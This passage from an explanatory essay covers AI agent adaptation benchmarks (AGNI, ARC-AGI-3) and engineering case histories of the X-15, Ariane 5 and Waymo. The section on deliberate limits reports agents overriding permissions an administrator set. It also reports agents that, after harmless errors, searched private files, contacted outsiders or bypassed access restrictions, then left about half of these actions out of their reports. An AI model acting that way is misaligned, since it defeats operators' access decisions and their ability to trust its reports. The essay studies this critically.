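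4. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution works, the old one fails and GPT-5.5 solves the altered task at least once in eight fresh attempts.
5. GPT-5.5 reads the fresh attempts. AGNI rejects the change if any attempt cheated, or if one succeeded without adapting.

The instruction and the grading program stay the same, and the agent gets no warning of the change.

In one task, the agent must count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a folder of log files. The obvious tool is grep, a text-search program. In the altered version, the logs store the same words in UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, examined the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspect,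 but it kept searching with grep and reported that the words were absent.

GPT-5.5 also rated the plausibility of the changes, giving 72 percent of the 345 altered test tasks a 4 or 5 out of 5. This is weak evidence that the changes are realistic, since the same model had invented them, but old encodings and forgotten settings are common enough on real computers.

### How much success falls

Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each task. Average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent on tasks from Endless Terminals, from 63.6 to 37.6 percent on the harder TB-Lite, and from 56.2 to 39.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. The drop in an agent's success rate when its environment changes but its task does not is the adaptation gap. These are the results for Endless Terminals, with small discrepancies from rounding:

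| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |

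GPT-5.4-mini scored about 2 points higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 points lower on the altered ones, so a designer who chose between them by their original scores would have picked the weaker model for the altered environments. The original scores were still somewhat informative, since the four best models on the original tasks were also the four best on the altered ones.

The gap can mislead when original success is low, because it cannot be larger than the original success rate. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 21.1 to 6.9 percent. The gap was only about 14 points, even though the model lost two-thirds of its original success.

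The gap also doesn't measure how often such changes happen. AGNI keeps only changes that break a working solution, but most changes to a real computer leave a given task unaffected. If changes like these affected one task in 20, average success on the first set would fall from 84.1 to about 82.6 percent. An operator whose systems seldom change may reasonably care more about the first column than the second.

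AGNI found its assumptions in runs by GPT-5.5, but other companies' models relied on them too. On all three sets, every model used the changed component in more than 90 percent of its runs on altered tasks. A vote among these models would therefore probably give less protection than a vote among the same number of models whose errors were independent.

Singh and colleagues then told each agent what had changed, but not how to deal with it. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 71.7 percent of the gap on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 percent for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing about the change in advance. An operator who is about to move a database can recover much of the loss by adding just a sentence to the agent's instructions, but this works only for changes the operator knows about.

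### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

An agent that gets no warning has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause and change its approach. GPT-5.5 labelled each step of the altered runs to show how far the agents got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose the cause in 78.5 percent and to revise its approach successfully in 77.5 percent, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3 and 47.1 percent.

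The weaker models often retried a failed approach, or a trivial variation of it, instead of investigating. Grok-4.20 did this in 40.7 percent of runs, compared with 9.8 percent for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok-4.20's next step was another retry 45 percent of the time.

Diagnosing a problem seems to help even when an agent can revise its approach without doing so. Grok-4.20 solved 64 percent of the tasks when it revised its approach after a diagnosis, and 20 percent when it revised without one. GPT-5.5 solved 96 and 68 percent, respectively. Some of this difference may arise because problems that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

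An agent can also recognise the problem and still fail to fix it. In one task, the agent had to recover an updated biography for a website, but a setting made the version-control program Git reuse an earlier decision to keep the old text. Git displayed a notice that it had done this. Kimi-2.6 noticed in both of its runs that Git had kept the old version. In one run it retrieved the new text, but in the other it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and declared the job finished.

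An agent can detect other changes only by testing its own work. In one run, GPT-5.5 built a login service but checked only that the program file existed. The service could not start because a setting on the computer pointed it to a missing file. In another run, GPT-5.5 launched the service, read the error and fixed the problem.

More reasoning before each step helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered tasks rose from 41.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 61.9 percent at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about 4 points lower at high effort.

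Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found the same weakness when the surprise was helpful. They planted a complete solution to the task in the agent's environment, for example as a file called solution.sh in its working folder. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 percent. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email and calendars, the help text offered a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". Agents saw this text in over 90 percent of runs and used the command in fewer than 7 percent.

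An agent might leave such a file alone because using it looks like cheating, and the measure counts that the same as an oversight. But the other results suggest that habit plays a large part. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them more successful but less likely to use a solution they had found. With more reasoning, agents used such solutions more often, and one model's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11 to 37 percent. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) offers a related explanation, arguing that current agents explore by varying their outputs at random instead of updating a predictive model of their surroundings.

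Engländer and colleagues also trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on varied terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solutions planted. The AppWorld-trained copy succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2 percent against 34.5), but the terminal-trained copy solved more of the tasks at least once in ten attempts (69.0 percent against 65.8). The AppWorld-trained copy tried a narrower range of approaches, so its extra attempts added less.

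### Why tool faults cause less trouble

These losses seem to conflict with the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that most models score near the maximum when tools fail or data formats change. They measure three kinds of robustness, each with the same formula:

robustness = success under changed conditions / success under normal conditions

The result is capped at 1. Fault robustness covers tool failures, injected with a probability of 0.2. Environment robustness covers changed formats, and prompt robustness covers rewording, tested with five paraphrases of each instruction. By the same formula, the seven models in AGNI's test average about 0.63 (53.4/84.1) on Endless Terminals.

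The choice of changes probably explains most of the difference. Rabanser and colleagues applied general changes that may not affect the agent's method, while AGNI discards any change that leaves the reference solution working. Tool faults and environment changes also require different responses. If each call to a tool fails independently one time in five, three tries will all fail less than 1 percent of the time, so an agent can handle these faults by retrying. But repeating a search for ordinary text in a UTF-16 file will never work. A high fault score may therefore reflect a habit of retrying that wastes time when the environment has really changed.

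The models differed most in prompt robustness. Some that handled broken tools well did noticeably worse when a request such as "cancel my subscription" became "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because the reworded task is no harder. Designers should therefore count users' phrasing among the things that may differ in deployment. One of the two benchmarks had only 26 tasks, so small differences between models on it mean little.

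### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could reduce the gap. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes the more successful of its attempts at each task more likely in future. Every version trained on 8,000 tasks, and only the mixture differed:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap |
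|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| 8,000 original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| 4,000 original tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| 4,000 original tasks and altered versions of the same ones | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Ordinary training widened the gap, raising success by about 21 points on the original tasks but only 4 on the altered ones, so most of what the model learned depended on familiar conditions. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones more than doubled success under changed conditions and lowered it by 0.7 points under the original ones. With 140 pairs of test tasks, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

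This is a much better tradeoff than most hedges offer. For example, widening the range of simulated conditions too far made a walking robot less accurate. One reason for the difference is that an altered task still contains most of the original. An agent that has to decode a log file must then count the lines as usual, so it also practices the ordinary skill. The last row of the table supports this explanation, because a model trained on only 4,000 distinct tasks, each in two versions, did at least as well on original tasks as one trained on 8,000.

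The agent also doesn't have to settle on one compromise for all conditions, because it can read an error message and choose its method accordingly. It has time to investigate before acting, whereas a robot that is losing its balance must react immediately.

The success rates in the table don't measure the time and computing power an agent spends checking its surroundings. The table also omits the computing power needed to make the altered tasks, which is substantial. Making 4,000 of them required at least 32,000 attempts by GPT-5.5, not counting those for rejected changes.

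*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that agents trained in imperfect environments did better both under noise and on standard benchmarks without it, while ordinary training lost much of its benefit once noise appeared. The paper suggests that such agents learn not to rely on brittle assumptions.

Singh and colleagues also improved performance on altered tasks without training on them, using a method called ECHO, which trains the model to predict the computer's responses as well as to complete tasks. After training on 8,000 original tasks, the model scored 68.7 percent on original tasks and 26.3 percent on altered ones, a gap of 42.4 points. It nearly matched the mixed training on altered tasks and did much better on original ones, so a designer who compared only the gaps would choose the wrong model.

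Singh and colleagues improved results further by having the model label the purpose of each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, and training it on the paired tasks with these labels. Success rose to 64.3 percent on original tasks and 37.9 percent on altered ones. Rewards tied to the labels worked less well. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had labelled a step as diagnosis or revision. The model then used those labels after 88 percent of failures instead of 32 percent, but 41 percent of its commands failed, up from 17 percent, and its success on altered tasks dropped to 25.1 percent.

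These results do not show that training helps with kinds of change it did not include. The test tasks were new, but AGNI had altered them with the same four types of change as the training tasks. Even so, the benefit was smaller on a new set of tasks, TB-Lite. The mixed training raised Qwen3-8B's success on altered tasks there from 2.7 percent to only 4.1 percent, or 5.0 percent with paired versions. The larger Qwen3-14B improved from 2.9 to 5.5 percent with paired versions, and its gap on TB-Lite narrowed only from 14.3 to 13.4 points.

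A stricter experiment would leave one type of change, such as altered permissions, out of training and then test only on that type. The results would probably be mixed, as in AgentRobustBench, where training with disturbed tools helped with some problems but not others. Learning to check for and diagnose problems probably carries over to new types of change better than learning particular fixes.

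### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation differently, using short, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, calibrated it on members of the public.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to as high as 100 percent during 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5. A common failure was to identify the effect of an action correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it about how the game worked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. Several smaller or open models released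 that autumn still scored below 6 percent.

Part of the rise came from the software around the model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the first set-up and 99.9 percent with the second. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by retaining its reasoning and summarising old context (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-6.2's perfect score also used the second set-up, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). These results fit the theory that an agent in an unknown environment needs its history, since an agent that loses its earlier deductions has to make them again.

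When its reasoning was preserved, GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The best current models can therefore work out an unfamiliar environment efficiently, at least when the rules are fixed and the goals are definite, as in these games.

That doesn't show how they would do on AGNI's tasks. A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that everything is unfamiliar, whereas an altered computer looks ordinary, so the agent first has to doubt a habit that has nearly always worked. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. GPT-5.5 solved 74.5 percent of the altered Endless Terminals tasks but scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Singh and colleagues did not test the models that now lead ARC-AGI-3, and those may well have smaller gaps than the models in the table.

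### When the obstacle is a deliberate limit

All of these tests expect the agent to overcome obstacles, but on a real computer someone may have put an obstacle there on purpose. Singh and colleagues illustrate adaptation with an agent that finds a folder set to read-only and restores its own permission to write there. This is good problem-solving if the setting was an accident, but if an administrator wanted to protect the folder's contents, the agent has overridden a decision it had no authority to change. The agent may see the same error message in both cases, and it receives the same reward for finishing the task.

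*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents respond to harmless errors such as a missing file or an unavailable web page. In 64.9 percent of 2,000 runs with these errors, the agent did something unsafe of at least medium severity, such as searching unrelated private files, contacting outsiders or bypassing an access restriction. Agents left about half of these actions out of their reports to the user. The 406 successful runs without errors included only one unsafe action of medium severity and none of high severity, so the errors seem to have prompted the unsafe behaviour. The researchers chose the errors and mostly tested models from the GPT-5 generation, so the 64.9 percent figure is not an estimate of how often deployed agents misbehave.

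The persistence that helps an agent adapt may also make it more dangerous. Runs with unsafe behaviour were longer on average than other runs that encountered errors, and in AGNI's tests the agents that adapted better kept going longer. Length alone proves little, because a longer run offers more opportunities to do something wrong. In a preliminary analysis by Jha and colleagues, stopping agents after a set number of steps prevented unsafe behaviour but also greatly reduced the number of tasks they completed. More reasoning did not reduce unsafe behaviour, although it had helped some models adapt.

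AGNI's selection of tasks could make this problem worse. AGNI discards any altered task that GPT-5.5 cannot solve, so an agent trained only on the remaining tasks never meets an obstacle where it should stop. AGNI also rejects changes that led GPT-5.5 to break an explicit requirement of the task, but limits are often unstated. Jha and colleagues suggest training agents to exit gracefully when something blocks a task. A designer could add tasks in which the correct response is to report the obstacle and ask, and reward that response as highly as completing other tasks. This would probably make the agent give up at some obstacles it could legitimately have removed.

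Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure whether agents complete tasks, not whether they behave safely, and propose environments that test whether agents respect access boundaries. They also recommend isolating agents and controlling their access while they run, which means the most important limits don't depend on the agent's judgement.

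## Records of deployed systems: aircraft, rockets and driverless cars

Every altered computer in AGNI's tests had a change that the system made on purpose and a problem that GPT-5.5 could solve. Machines in service also meet conditions that nobody chose, sometimes several at once, and the resulting problems may have no solution. Three well-documented cases each tested one hedge in such conditions: an adaptive controller on the X-15 rocket plane, duplicate guidance units on the Ariane 5 rocket, and the human staff who back up Waymo's driverless cars. The X-15 and Ariane 5 controllers were far simpler than a modern AI agent, but they too turned measurements into actions faster than a person could.

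### How the X-15's controller adapted

The X-15 research aircraft made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 14 kilometres, and its highest flight reached 108 kilometres, where there is almost no air. Its tail surfaces therefore had a strong effect at low altitude and practically none at the peak of that flight.

This made it hard to choose the controller's gain, which is how far the controller moves the surfaces to correct a given error in rotation. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low, and overshoots each correction and oscillates if it is too high. Two of the three X-15s had conventional controllers with fixed gains. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

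According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and had begun to oscillate slightly. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the loop would become unstable. The MH-96 raised the gain when these oscillations were weaker than a preset level and lowered it when they were stronger.

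Suppose the loop starts to oscillate when the gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the control surfaces reaches 1. In dense air, where the effectiveness is 2, the gain settles at 0.5. In thinner air, where the effectiveness is 0.5, it settles at 2. The aircraft's response depends on the product, so it feels the same to the pilot in both. Like the learned adaptation in walking robots, the controller worked from the vehicle's own movements, so it didn't need to measure speed or air density.

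The adaptive controller helped most as the aircraft fell back into the atmosphere, when conditions changed fastest. It damped out most of the aircraft's swinging before the air thickened, while the fixed-gain aircraft often kept swinging into the dangerous part of the descent. When engineers altered the aerodynamics in a simulator until the aircraft was impossible to fly unaided, the adaptive controller still made its handling acceptable.

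In most other phases of flight, pilots rated the two kinds of controller about equally. Thompson and Welsh note in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the fixed-gain X-15s handled satisfactorily at more than six times the speed of sound. The compromise of using fixed gains therefore worked much better than its designers might have feared, and the adaptive controller's extra complexity had to be justified by its advantage at high altitude.

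It also had two weaknesses. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could all contain frequencies that passed through the filter and lowered the gain when the loop was not oscillating. A large, slow command could also saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the gain kept rising after it should have stopped.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 that day on a planned climb to about 76 kilometres. The aircraft carried several experiments, including a probe in a wingtip pod that was running on a high-altitude flight for the first time. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timetable from which these intervals follow:

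| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Arcing in the probe's motor begins to disturb the electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1 min 33 s | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to direct control of the steering rockets |
| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
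| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The control surfaces begin to oscillate |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

The electrical noise repeatedly lowered the gain. This would hardly have mattered in dense air, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to switch the small rockets that steered the X-15 above the atmosphere. To save fuel, it armed them automatically when its average gain rose above 90 percent of the maximum and disarmed them when the average fell below 60 percent. This rule was sensible because a high gain normally meant thin air, but the noise kept the gain low even there. According to Thompson and Welsh, the automatic rockets were off for nearly the whole of the flight above the atmosphere, and no cockpit indicator showed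 it.

Adams eventually used a separate stick to fire the rockets by hand, but apparently misread the display and turned the nose further away from the direction of travel. At about 73 kilometres the aircraft was flying sideways and began to spin.

During the spin, the gain went wrong in the opposite direction, climbing to its maximum because large commands and fast rotation masked the signals that would normally have reduced it. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 kilometres and descended into thickening air with a gain suited to near-vacuum. The tail surfaces swung back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up at about 18 kilometres, killing Adams.

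The kind of saturation seen in the final oscillation was a known weakness. NASA describes two earlier flights on which it briefly made X-15-3 uncontrollable in roll, but nobody had prepared for it to appear after an electrical fault, a misread display and a spin.

### Two explanations of the same accident

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky mainly blame the adaptive controller. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 on a computer, modelling the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, went into a spin and developed the same kind of oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams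 did.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, mathematically proven to be stable under stated conditions. The new controller completed the flight despite the simulated fault. They conclude that with such a controller all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

That conclusion is too strong. The 80 percent loss was an assumption based on the radio transcript, chosen partly in the belief that no recorded flight data existed. Thompson and Welsh had published recordings of the altitude, gain and surface position from the flight, and these point to noise and disarmed rockets instead. The model includes the main engine and the movable surfaces as controls but omits the steering rockets, which were the only effective means of steering at the top of the climb. The new controller was also designed with knowledge of the accident. Its equations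 contain terms for lost surface effectiveness and for surfaces reaching their limits, so it had to handle unknown values of conditions that designers in 1967 had not foreseen.

Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, give more weight to the electrical, control and instrument failures and their effect on the pilot's decisions. In a related human-factors analysis, Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to managers who did not require environmental testing of experimental equipment unless it was critical to flight, so the arcing probe was never tested this way. The main attitude display also had two modes, one of which pilots used only occasionally, and Adams's movements were consistent with mistaking one mode for the other.

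People on the ground had clear signs of trouble. Their data became erratic one minute after release, and a controller noticed that the aircraft's readings disagreed with radar. Adams reported warning lights and later the loss of two dampers, but the flight controller kept saying the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft could very likely have survived if ground control had called off the mission at that stage. They also think turning off the MH-96 when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

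Their account fits the recorded events better, and in it the adaptive controller is still a major cause of the crash. An X-15 with fixed gains had no automatic rule that could disarm its rockets because of noise, and its gains could not rise during a spin. But the arcing might have upset its instruments too, so nobody can say that it would have landed safely.

### A narrower kind of adaptation

NASA returned to some of these ideas for the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries its Artemis Moon missions. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes a conventional controller whose gains follow a schedule prepared before launch. An adaptive part multiplies the controller's output by a number that normally stays close to 1. It raises the number if the rocket responds too weakly and lowers it if the commands contain rapid oscillations,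 a feature modelled partly on the X-15. Otherwise, the number drifts back to 1.

An early version kept the multiplier between 0.5 and 2, so the adaptive part could at most halve or double a gain that already suited that stage of the flight. It could not carry a gain meant for near-vacuum into dense air. The engineers also rejected the MH-96's practice of raising the gain until an oscillation begins. In simulations, the adaptive part let the rocket tolerate a larger gain error, by an average of 5 decibels, or a factor of about 1.8.

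The adaptive part flew on Artemis I in November 2022. The multiplier stayed within 10 percent of 1 for most of the ascent but changed more in one axis as the boosters burned out. The flight therefore showed that the adaptive part did no harm when conditions were close to the forecast. The evidence that it could rescue a rocket comes from simulations and from tests on an F/A-18 jet, in which it suppressed a structural vibration that engineers had deliberately made unstable. The jet tests were much closer than the Artemis flight to the situation in which the MH-96 failed.

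### Two identical guidance units on Ariane 5

Ariane 5 had a different kind of protection, a backup inertial reference unit. These units work out a rocket's orientation and movement from its rotation and acceleration. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, one unit was active and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. Both had the same hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on the successful Ariane 4.

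The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a software function that had no use in flight. The function aligned the inertial reference units with gravity and north while the rocket stood on the pad. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode so that they could restart an interrupted countdown without realigning the units, which took 45 minutes or more. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it because it seemed unwise to change software that worked.

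The board traced the loss of the rocket through these steps:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, which made one value in the alignment function unusually large.
2. The software tried to convert the value into a 16-bit signed integer, a format whose largest number is 32,767. The value was too large, which produced an error.
3. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
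4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer processed it as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air, began to break apart about 39 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, and destroyed itself.

The alignment function would have switched itself off about 10 seconds after the overflow.

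The large safety margin on Ariane 4 was falsely reassuring. Suppose the value had peaked at 10,000 on that rocket, less than a third of the limit. If it grows in proportion to horizontal speed, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5, over the limit. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep at least 20 percent of the computer's capacity in reserve and reasoned that these three could not grow too large.

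Both units were still in working order when they shut down. The shutdown rule made sense for a random hardware fault, because a damaged unit should hand over to a working one. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the whole programme had concentrated on such faults. The overflow, however, was certain to occur in both units, so the second one gave no protection.

Unlike in the X-15 case, the condition that the design failed to handle was known in advance. Engineers had calculated Ariane 5's trajectory, but the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. Full simulations of the flight used software stand-ins for the units, partly on the grounds that the real ones had already qualified. The board concluded that tests with simulated acceleration signals from the planned trajectory would have exposed the fault. The same failure occurred when investigators later ran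 the software with the actual flight path.

A backup with different software might have survived, for example by storing the value in a larger format. But a second team working from the same specification would also have had no trajectory data and the same instruction to shut down after an error. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the corrections the European Space Agency adopted, which included turning off the alignment function after lift-off, keeping the processor running after a fault, and testing the units' electronics with real trajectories. They did not include replacing one of the identical units with a different design. That was reasonable given what the board had found, since testing a design against a known trajectory costs less than developing a second design that might not cope with it.

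### Waymo's human backup in a power cut

Waymo's cars can stop and request help, which neither the X-15 nor Ariane 5 could do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic signals out across the city. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over.

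An invented example shows why a backup that works well on ordinary days can fail in this way. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to deal with a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute, and the fleet normally sends 5. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in 20 years. But if a power cut raises the rate to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute and reaches 150 after a quarter of an hour. The next car to join will wait seven and a half minutes, probably at a junction.

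All the cars relied on the same group of staff for human backup. More staff would have helped, though they would have been idle nearly all the time. In Ariane 5, by contrast, more backup copies would not have helped, because they would all have had the same fault. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Letting the cars decide more on their own reduces the staff's workload, but it also means a person is less likely to catch a wrong decision at an unusual junction. Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so its figure of 7,000 crossings can't be turned into a failure rate.

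### Closed freeway lanes

In April and May 2026, Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo temporarily restricted the cars' driving and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called their operation there "an imminent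 hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company had already halted freeway rides once that year. Pulling out of freeways is a hedge against a difficult environment, like standardising a factory for a robot, but it makes the service slower or less useful.

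Two more recalls followed on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerned how the cars handled closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy and said the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars for that problem on 6 November.

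Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but they differ from one another, so a layout that confuses one may not confuse the next. Cars running the same software lack this variation, so a designer should expect several to make the same mistake, as when three entered one closure. But one good correction can also reach every car within days.

A poor correction also reaches every car in the fleet. In November, federal regulators opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company installed an update meant to prevent them. Cars were also still entering road closures months after the June recall, which suggests a similar difficulty. Roadworks vary in their cones, signs and lane markings, so a correction based on past incidents may not cover the next arrangement.

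These incidents are compatible with a very good average record. According to Claims Journal, Waymo says that its cars do better than statistically comparable human drivers and drastically reduce crashes that cause injuries.

As with the survey robots, the average and the worst case support different decisions. A passenger choosing between a Waymo car and an ordinary driver for a trip across town should care mostly about the average, while a regulator responsible for people working behind cones on a freeway has good reason to act on a rare failure before it injures someone. California's order accordingly restricted the cars only where the problem had appeared and left them on city streets.

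### How much weight these records can bear

One accident is very weak evidence about whether adaptive controllers are more dangerous than fixed ones. X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights. If every flight had carried the same risk, the chance that the one fatal loss would involve X-15-3 was about one in three. The aircraft also had different displays, and it was considered the best of the three for flights above the atmosphere, so it may have flown more of the dangerous missions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of X-15-3 as the first and only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is reassuring only to the extent that such vehicles have flown often, and a list of accidents doesn't include the number of safe flights.

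A record can be much stronger evidence of how a failure happened than of how often to expect it. The cause of the Ariane 5 failure is about as certain as the cause of an accident can be, because software given the same inputs fails in the same way, and investigators recovered both units and reproduced the error. Nobody can rerun the X-15 accident, which involved a pilot, a damaged electrical supply and a ground crew. After half a century of study, specialists still disagree about how much the controller contributed to it.

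Waymo's record comes closest to having a control group, but the comparison with other people's driving is not an experiment. The company chooses where its cars operate and withdraws them when conditions become too difficult, as it did during the power cut, so its total excludes some of the hardest miles. In its account of the power cut, Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving, but 100 million miles is still too few to measure very rare events. If a type of disaster happened on average once every 100 million miles, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing none over that distance.

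Failures also attract far more study than hedges that work. Over its 65 flights, the MH-96 had eight electronic component failures that only maintenance technicians noticed. NASA explains that each channel had a duplicate, and when one failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate. Redundancy handles random faults like these well. Investigators have written at length about the flight that killed Adams, while the eight failures take up one sentence in a technical report. A designer who read only accident reports would greatly underestimate both redundancy and adaptivity.

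The opposite mistake is to assume that a hedge would have prevented failures in systems that didn't have it. VanZwieten and colleagues cite a review of reusable launch vehicles from 1990 to 2002, according to which better guidance and control might have mitigated 41 percent of the failures that began in other systems. They also name three rockets lost in the 1990s that a controller like theirs might have saved. These are expert judgements made after the causes were known, and they leave out any successful flights that the additional software might have caused to fail.

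Designers can reduce this bias by recording what a hedge does on every flight or trip, including the uneventful ones. On Artemis I, the adaptive multiplier for roll was more active than simulations had predicted, although it stayed within safe limits. Engineers found that the likely cause was friction in the engine mountings, which their model had left out.
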